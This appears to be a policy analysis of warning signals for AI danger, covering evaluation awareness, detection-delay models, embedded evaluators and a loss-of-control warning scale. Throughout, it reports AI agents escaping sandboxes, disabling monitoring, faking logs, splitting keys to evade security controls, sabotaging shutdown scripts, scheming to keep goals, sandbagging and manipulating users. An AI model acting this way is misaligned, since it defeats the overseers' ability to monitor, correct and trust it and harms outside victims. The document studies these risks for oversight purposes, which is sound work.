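| Company data | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

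Public signals and internal evaluations overlap a little. For example, outsiders can test the research skills of released models, and companies publish some results on misaligned behaviour in their system cards.

Outsiders can estimate how many researchers a company employs from sources such as LinkedIn, but a fall in that number may come very late. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. A company might keep hiring until AI can do the last tasks that need people, such as setting the direction of research. Growing staff numbers are therefore weak evidence that full automation is far away.

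For compute, the warning sign is a shift towards internal inference, where a company runs models for its own work. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 40 to serve customers. If both amounts double, the company may simply have grown. If internal use rises to 40 units and customer use to 80, internal use goes from a quarter of customer use to half, which suggests more automation. Outsiders can make rough estimates from what companies spend, but those estimates rarely separate internal agents from other uses. In 2024, many leading companies also stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining.

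Compute's share of research spending is simple to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else devotes 75% of its spending to compute. If it spends another $2 billion on running agents, that share rises to 83%. A larger training run at the same price would have the same effect, so the share is useful mainly alongside a breakdown of how the compute is used. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

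Some of the most revealing measures are among those that Chan and colleagues suggest reporting confidentially. Records of subversion attempts would describe what the AI system tried to do, how staff caught it, how serious the attempt was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal. They would include attempts that failed and hurt nobody, many of which would probably fall outside California's reporting law. Governments could publish industry-wide totals without exposing any company's weaknesses. A rising total could reflect more attempts or better monitoring, and the totals would omit attempts that went undetected.

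OpenAI's November report has sections on how researchers divide their time, what they think of AI tools and how spending on agents compares with labour costs. Chan and colleagues rated the corresponding measures at most moderately sensitive. The report has no section on subversion attempts or AI's part in high-stakes decisions, as one would expect when a company chooses what to publish.

Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to track research automation and expect outsiders' inferences from indirect signals to be "far less reliable". But a company that publishes alone may help its competitors and attract regulators' attention. They therefore suggest joint commitments, or agreements to share information through governments.

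The amount of human code review in open-source projects is a public measure that partly fills the gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that leading open-source AI projects produced more code up to June 2026, while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code submitted in bulk by automated accounts received far fewer still. This is evidence that people are reviewing code less closely in those projects, although some of the code may need less discussion, and the leading companies may review their own code differently.

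### Numbers without a threshold

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticises Chan and colleagues' measures because they don't show whether, or at what figure, a company should slow down. For example, if agents complete 46% of a company's two-to-four-hour tasks this year and 60% next year, the company still wouldn't know whether to slow down. The paper also describes the measures as lagging, which Chan and colleagues accept for many of them, but not for scores on research tests.

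Anthropic and OpenAI have written thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Neither definition specifies a success rate, a number of staff or a share of compute that would meet the threshold.

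A numerical threshold is hard to apply without an agreed unit of measurement. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI's 46% looks close to that level, but it covers tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution. An observer could conclude that the industry is close to the threshold or far from it, depending on which figure they used.

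Comprehension audits use an examination instead of a numerical threshold. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The audits address a problem described by OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who has written that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. But the result depends on the auditors' judgement, and a team that understands its research could still be building something dangerous.

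Some researchers doubt that any precise limit would work. One of the 25 whom Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed in 2026 objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. This objection is stronger against using a number to halt research than against using one to start an outside review. An unnecessary review does far less harm than an unnecessary halt, so the number that triggers a review can be less exact.

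### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for internal evaluations because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be tested could pass every safety test and then act differently in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of test cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

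Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

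Suspicion could explain some of that improvement but probably not all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same, at 3.3%, even though Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs and always behaves well when it does. In the other 4% it misbehaves one time in ten, so the evaluation would find misbehaviour in 0.4% of runs. If the model suspected a test in only 20% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 8% of all real tasks, 20 times the measured rate.

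Testers could look only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, but that would leave 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). The model might also have been suspicious without writing it down.

Test results can also be too unfavourable. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a hacking test, it had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A model may behave better when it thinks its character is being judged, but worse when it thinks its targets aren't real. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming every result is too favourable.

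This problem affects users' public posts less because the posts come from ordinary work, although Gemini sometimes treated a real conversation as a test. Companies have an even better source in the logs of their own agents' daily work. Chan and colleagues note that real research involves longer and more complicated exchanges than tests can simulate, so those logs can reveal behaviour that a staged test would not produce.

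### How weak tests delay a warning

A test can also miss an ability the model isn't trying to hide, because of how testers set it up or because it has become too easy for models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the ceiling of all Anthropic's hacking evaluations.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of the resulting delay. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that AI moves up it by one step per period. A test can show that a model has reached a certain level, but failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Once AI has moved *x* steps past a danger threshold, the chance that testers have noticed is:

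*P* = 1 − e^(−*kx*)

Here *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, which correspond to *k* = 2 and *k* = 0.5. If testers detect the crossing, the average delay is 0.5 steps with the strong tests and 1.5 with the weak ones. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. If a step took 3.6 months, as a doubling of METR's time horizon does, the delays would be about 1.8 and 5.4 months.

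The results are worse if testing is sparser above the threshold, for example because nobody has built tests for abilities that no AI system has yet shown. In this version of the model, sensitivity drops to 0.1 at one step past the threshold.

| Steps past the threshold | Strong tests | Weak tests | Strong tests that thin out | Weak tests that thin out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 86% | 39% |
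| 2 | 98% | 63% | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 92% | 91% | 59% |

The scale ends five steps past the threshold, so weak testing that thins out at higher levels has about a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether, compared with 8% if the testers had kept up the same modest effort. If the threshold itself lies in the thinly tested range, the chance of missing it is above 80%, however good the easier tests are.

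The lesson is to build tests for levels just above the threshold before any model reaches them. Bova and colleagues also warn that testers who test only for the gravest dangers would lose track of how quickly models were approaching the threshold. They recommend dividing the effort between severe dangers and abilities close to the current frontier.

The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured *k* for a real set of tests. The model also leaves out false alarms and puts dangers as different as hacking and deception on one scale. Its basic formula treats *k* as independent of the AI system's goals, but a system that deliberately underperformed on the tests would make them least sensitive where the danger was greatest. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities,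 even though companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-ins.

### Results a company would rather not find

Competition affects how thoroughly a company tests its AI for dangers, because a company that spends another month on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Bova and colleagues observe that leading companies typically give outside evaluators little time, and they expect competition to draw money away from tests for the most severe dangers.

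Staff may not act even on a clear result. Bova and colleagues describe motivated reasoning, in which staff dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then work to justify the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. These staff might add new tests to support their conclusion. In June, OpenAI's staff advised that a hacking test need not stop after a monitoring tool had raised an alert, though nobody outside the company has shown that a deadline influenced them.

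Published results can also describe a safer model than the one inside the company. If a developer reports only the risks that remain after adding safeguards, readers don't learn how the model behaves without them. Staff may be using that unprotected version, and someone who stole the weights might be able to remove the safeguards. Readers need results with and without safeguards to judge how much the model's safety depends on them working.

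Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also understate how automated their research is, for fear of government intervention. Outsiders could detect missing results more easily if companies announced before each release which tests they would run. They could then ask about any test that was on the list but not in the system card.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work within AI companies, where they can see evidence that public tests can't provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

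In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (a safety lab), and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Inside access has produced findings that a company might not have published on its own. In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

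Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Both have daily access, but bank examiners act for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. METR's right to publish without a veto is valuable because Anthropic would attract attention if it ended the arrangement after a critical report, though it would attract less if it let the arrangement lapse a year later.

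A company may have a good reason to redact the details of a security flaw, but it could use the same power to remove the one figure that shows how serious a problem is. Readers could better judge whether a redaction was justified if evaluators marked each one and were free to object to it publicly. A month's delay in publication would hardly affect a legislature, but it could hurt other companies, which may act on a disclosure quickly. Anthropic began searching its own records within two days of OpenAI's disclosure in July.

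The agreed scope may matter most, because evaluators can't report on records they never see. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* summarises four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues have proposed for audits of AI companies. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how things work in practice. A voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum is less demanding. It sets conditions for independence, access and transparency but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. Outsiders therefore learn little from the announcement of an embedded evaluator until the company publishes the scope.

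### The channels side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has measured sensitivity or false alarm rates for most of these channels. "False alarms" is how often a signal would appear when the danger of misuse, loss of control or unsupervised research automation is not growing.

| Channel | Lead time | Coverage | False alarms | Who can distort it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
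| Incident databases | Short, because most entries follow harm, sometimes by years | Broad but uneven, because they depend on news coverage | Many if read as a trend, because more searching adds entries | Companies, cheaply, by staying silent; campaigners, with some work, by finding overlooked cases |
| Users' public posts | Short to medium, because small failures can precede serious ones | Narrow, because most posts come from software developers on X | Many, because ordinary errors can look like scheming | Almost anyone, for almost nothing, by faking a screenshot |
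| Disclosures of break-ins | Short, because the public heard between five days and eight months later | Narrow, because someone has to search the records | Few, because logs usually confirm the event | Companies, cheaply, by not searching |
| Legal reports and safety documents | Short for incidents, because public summaries are yearly; medium for missing safety checks | Narrow, because the legal definitions exclude many incidents | Some, because a missing document may be only a procedural failure | Companies, cheaply, by promising less or reading the definitions narrowly |
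| Data centres and chips | Long, because large sites take years to build | Medium, because Epoch AI tracks about 46% of the world's AI compute | Many, because careful companies build large sites too | Owners, at great expense for a gigawatt site; tenants can hide cheaply |
| Spending and securities filings | Medium to long, because companies pay before they can use the chips | Narrow, because filings cover what matters to investors | Many, because spending also follows demand and bubbles | Companies, at legal risk if they lie but cheaply if they are vague |
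| Interest rates | Unknown, because nobody has seen them predict an AI danger | Broad but vague, because they reflect the whole economy | Many, because inflation and government debt move them | Hardly anyone, because moving the market costs too much |
| Job postings | Medium, because hiring can precede a product by months | Narrow, because companies also recruit privately | Many, because a vacancy has many possible causes | Companies, for almost nothing, by editing a web page |
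| Resignations and staff warnings | Unpredictable, from weeks to years before a failure | Narrow, because most staff can't discuss confidential details | Many, because people leave for ordinary reasons | Employers, cheaply, through confidentiality agreements; staff, by giving up pay or shares |
| Releases and delays | Short for misuse and often none for internal dangers, because use inside the company comes first | Narrow, because unannounced models leave no trace | Some, because chip shortages and politics also cause delays | Companies, at the cost of lost sales for a delay but cheaply for secrecy |
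| Public capability tests | Medium to long, because trends give months or years of warning | Medium, because they cover released models and mostly software | Some, because scores can exceed practical ability | Developers, fairly cheaply, by training for the test or choosing which results to show |
| Internal evaluations | Long, because they can begin during training | Deep within one company but absent elsewhere | Some, because artificial tests can provoke unusual behaviour | Companies, cheaply, by withholding results; models, at no cost, by behaving differently in tests |
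| Embedded evaluators | Long, minus any delay in publication | Deep, but only within the agreed scope | Fewer, because evaluators can check logs and question staff | Companies, at some risk to their reputation, by narrowing the scope or redacting |

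## Combining several signals into one warning

Every channel in the comparison is late, narrow, easy to distort or prone to false alarms. The Cold War analysts who developed "indications and warning" had a similar problem, so they looked for patterns across many kinds of evidence. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published a scale of warning levels that applies the same approach to loss of control over AI.

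### How Cold War analysts looked for patterns

*The Monitoring of War Indicators* (Patton, 1959) describes how US analysts listed in advance the steps the Soviet Union would have to take before a war. They grouped the steps into four stages, from long-term military preparations to actions just before an attack. Even ordinary signs, such as closed underground stations and missing fire engines in Moscow, could help confirm a suspicion that the city was preparing its civil defences. When one major sign appeared, the analysts asked their sources to look for the others that should accompany it.

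Patton wanted warnings to become stronger in steps. Analysts would first report general unease, then warn that war might be imminent if certain further events happened, and finally say they expected an attack. Officials could therefore start preparing before anyone was sure.

A sign is useful only if it fits one explanation better than the others. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, took 28 of the 123 war indicators then in use and asked five experienced people to score each against seven explanations, including a surprise attack, a limited war and a diplomatic crisis. Scores ran from −2 (strong evidence against) to +2 (strong evidence for). The five sometimes disagreed because they understood the explanations differently, and clearer definitions removed much of the discrepancy. The scores for limited war and guerrilla war were so similar that these indicators were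 of little use in distinguishing the two.

The same exercise would help with AI. A rise in posts about disobedient agents would fit "more people use agents" about as well as "agents have become less obedient", so it can't show which is true.

### Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose seven indicators of loss of control after four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

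| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate | In an experiment, Claude 3 Opus rewrote its new instructions to protect its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2% of users who were easy to manipulate and behaved well with the rest |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots |
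| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, data or tools beyond what the task allows | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only matched the intended one in training | A game-playing agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when researchers moved it |
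| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or truthful | User ratings reward persuasive answers over truthful ones |

The warning levels depend on where and how often these behaviours appear, and in what combinations. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Conditions, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
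| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can act outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
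| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals, with effects spreading across connected systems |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the level in February. They warned that dangerous systems might already be in use at scale by Level 4, so a government that waited for that level could act too late.

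### Was the summer really Level 2?

On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the break-ins involving OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. Its reasons were that the behaviour had moved beyond testing and that all the incidents involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

The institute's own analysis supports a higher level. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face case and three in the AISI case, where an agent used fake identities to push malicious code. Two indicators in the same context are enough for Level 3. A shorter version of the scale in the February report omits this rule, which might explain the lower rating.

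| Condition | On 6 August | By the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3: consistent pattern across production incidents | Partly, because the agents reached real systems but during tests | Stronger, because the Medicare case arose from ordinary research |
| Level 3: two or more indicators together | Yes | Yes |
| Level 4: widespread production incidents | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Level 4: three or more indicators in one case | Yes, in AISI's | Yes |
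| Level 4: strategic concealment | Arguably, through the fake identities | Stronger, because agents had also faked activity logs |
| Level 4: measurable harm | Yes, but limited | Yes, but limited |
| Level 4: undermining safety mechanisms | Arguably, by escaping test environments | Yes, because OpenAI's agents had disabled monitoring |

*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes another case of evading safeguards, in which an OpenAI agent published a secret access key on a code-sharing site, splitting it into pieces to get past security controls. The article also reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. The scale doesn't specify how many incidents, or over what period, count as "widespread", so it is unclear whether 30 would qualify.

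Level 3 fits the August evidence best. By October there was a reasonable case for Level 4, depending on whether that level requires only a system that undermines safety mechanisms or also requires widespread incidents. One could even argue for Level 1 in August by treating all the hacking tests as controlled evaluations, although they had real victims.

Level 4 may also be too easy to reach. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues linked the coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 to three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident also involved concealment and lost data, so it met every condition in the first part of Level 4 except that it wasn't widespread. Yet they described the incident as isolated and quickly contained. Counting indicators measures the variety of bad behaviour in a case, which can be high even when the damage is small.

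### How the probabilities add up

The earlier formula for the share of alarms that are real comes from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous development is under way. If a signal with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false alarm rate then appears, the chance rises to about 17%.

Odds make it easier to add more signals:

new odds = old odds × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

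A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The signal multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, which gives 4 to 19. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises them to 16 to 19, or about 46%. "Independent" here means that, once we know whether the danger is present, seeing one signal doesn't make the other more or less likely.

| What the observer sees (invented numbers) | Odds of danger | Probability |
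|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One signal | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| One signal and a report that merely repeats it | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| One signal and a second source that repeats it half the time and checks for itself otherwise | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Two independent signals | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| One signal, while an independent second one fails to appear | 1 to 19 | 5% |

People easily forget the last row because they notice alarms more than silence. Even when nothing is wrong, someone who watches ten independent channels like these should expect two alarms on average, and would get at least two about 62% of the time. Reporting only the alarms would make a normal month look frightening. Most real channels are less sensitive than this, so their silence is weaker evidence of safety.

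The starting probability matters just as much. The same two independent signals would raise a starting probability of 1% to 14%, and one of 20% to 80%. People can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to act.

### Many reports from one source

Several news stories are weak confirmation if they all rely on the same source, as the reports of the Loss of Control Observatory's July figure did. In the example above, a reader who treated three articles about one signal as three independent signals would estimate the danger at 77%, when the estimate should have stayed at 17%.

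Separate events can also have a shared cause. The institute pointed out that the summer's incidents shared three conditions: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Because these weaknesses in testing contributed to all of the incidents, they are strong evidence that several organisations contained their tests poorly, but weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use.

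Two related signals can provide different evidence. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, but the search found different models attacking different victims, so it added evidence.

### An illustrative watch list

Combining warning signs is most useful when they come from different kinds of sources. If two independent signals each have a false alarm rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 80%, requiring both before raising an alarm lowers the false alarm rate to 4% but also lowers sensitivity to 64%.

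The following list is only an illustration. The thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested them on past cases.

| Danger | Combination and threshold | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape oversight | Within three months, two developers confirm that agents disabled or evaded monitoring outside a hacking test, and at least 9% of the Loss of Control Observatory's incidents score 7 or more (about 4% did in its first study) | Developers searched more records, and users stopped posting about minor cases | Ask how many runs each developer searched, and rescore older posts with the current settings |
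| AI research outruns supervision | METR reports a 50% time horizon of 80 hours, and two developers report that agents complete at least 70% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | Developers trained for the tests, and staff handed over easier tasks | Run new private tasks, and compare success rates within each type of task |
| Criminals gain new hacking abilities | Independent testers find that a newly released model can complete a simulated attack no earlier public model could, and within three months attackers are exploiting previously unknown flaws at twice the previous year's rate | Defenders became better at noticing attacks | Investigate a random sample of the attacks for evidence of AI use |
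| A much larger model escapes proper testing | Epoch AI estimates that a site has passed 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its main user publishes no new risk assessment within six months | The site is serving existing models to customers | Ask the company for its largest training run and how it divides the site's compute |
| A company neglects safety | Three people in senior safety posts leave within 60 days, and the next system card omits a promised test | The company reorganised, or reported the test elsewhere | Ask who took over the posts, and request the test result |

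OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring would have met part of the first threshold. Under Patton's approach, an observer would then have issued a conditional warning and asked other developers whether they had looked for the same behaviour. Waiting until every part of the threshold was met would have delayed both steps.

Outsiders should set their own thresholds, because a company could choose one it never expects to cross. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, argues that AI companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others scrutinise them. Outsiders would also need to revise their list of indicators regularly. Patton warned that such lists often become obsolete quickly, and in 1959 the analysts still had no satisfactory list for missiles. Revisions should follow a fixed schedule so that nobody can cancel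 a warning by changing a threshold during an alarm.

### Can anyone read the signs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that warning signs help much without a theory of what they mean. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an essay on the book's website, they compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in its submersible, the Titan. OceanGate answered critics of the Titan's carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. After a few more dives, the Titan imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

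OceanGate might have known which readings were dangerous if it had had a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI researchers are in a worse position, because they don't know how an AI system's goals will change as it becomes more intelligent. Researchers also can't reliably tell whether a model that misbehaves in an experiment is acting strategically or playing a role it has learned from stories.

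This is a serious problem for the calculation above, which uses invented error rates. Bayes' rule can help catch mistakes such as double counting, but a precise probability of catastrophe calculated this way would mostly reflect the assumed numbers.

However, OceanGate could have acted without a complete theory, because a threshold that triggers an inspection needs much less theory than one that predicts a disaster. In 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, refused to authorise tests with people aboard until the company had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. The company could have adopted a rule to stop diving after any permanent change in strain, and to scan the hull before continuing, without predicting when the hull would fail.

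The reply works well for hacking or poor containment, where investigators know roughly what to look for. It is much weaker for a highly capable system that hides its goals, because no known inspection would reliably reveal them. A watch list also wouldn't help if such a system gave no sign before it acted.

### Would a warning change anything?

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a danger clear enough to prompt action. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people may get used to each small step. An AI system's first attempt to escape is news, but a slightly better attempt a year later seems familiar. They also expect any clear disaster to involve a fairly weak AI system, since a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. Companies could then blame criminals or argue that a more intelligent model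 would solve the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares give COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus experiments. When they wrote in August 2025, such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions.

Contributors to online AI safety forums have proposed conditions for an effective warning shot. People must notice it, believe AI was responsible, and have time to act. They must also have a suitable policy ready and want to restrain AI development instead of speeding it up. A cyberattack could fail the last condition, because victims may respond by buying more AI for defence.

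Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open technologies for protecting software and agents. Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Better defensive tools might have helped, but Platformer saw the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on open models.

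Commentators also debated the word "rogue". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the attack the clearest warning shot so far that AI was approaching dangerous levels of ability. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward said in Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argued that the word obscured important issues, but reported that the incidents had led increasingly concerned researchers to call for a slowdown. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned that self-serving hype could lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

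Still, according to the institute, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI paused some training, and California's governor proposed wider reporting rules. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies calling for greater oversight.

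The law changed more slowly. On 22 July, Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the attack would finally lead to AI safety regulation. More than four months later, California's threshold for reporting an incident hadn't changed. Companies had responded to the warning with expensive changes within weeks, but they didn't yet have a new legal duty to report a similar attack.

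### Why set thresholds beforehand?

Thresholds agreed in advance address some of these problems. They don't depend on whether an event is still newsworthy, so the fifth escape counts as much as the first. They can also refer to actions instead of motives. For example, a threshold can be met when an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone thinks the agent went rogue. And because the thresholds are public, neither campaigners nor companies can easily change them after an incident to exaggerate or excuse it.

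Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a crisis tends to favour whichever plan is ready, good or bad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that governments should halt frontier AI development now, without waiting for a clearer warning. Someone who disagrees about a halt can still accept that officials should draft their response before they need it.

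OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports both sides. Its written threshold for "Critical" hacking ability appears to have contributed to the costly pause in August, although Astra was on sale by mid-September. The June alert about the test that led to the Hugging Face attack had no required response, so the decision was left to people who could explain the alert away.

A public threshold also depends on someone finding and reporting the event. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asked whether OpenAI had come forward voluntarily or because it expected investigators to find out, and how many similar events had stayed unknown. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* considered it lucky that anyone had discovered the attack, and called for mandatory logging of untested models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents.
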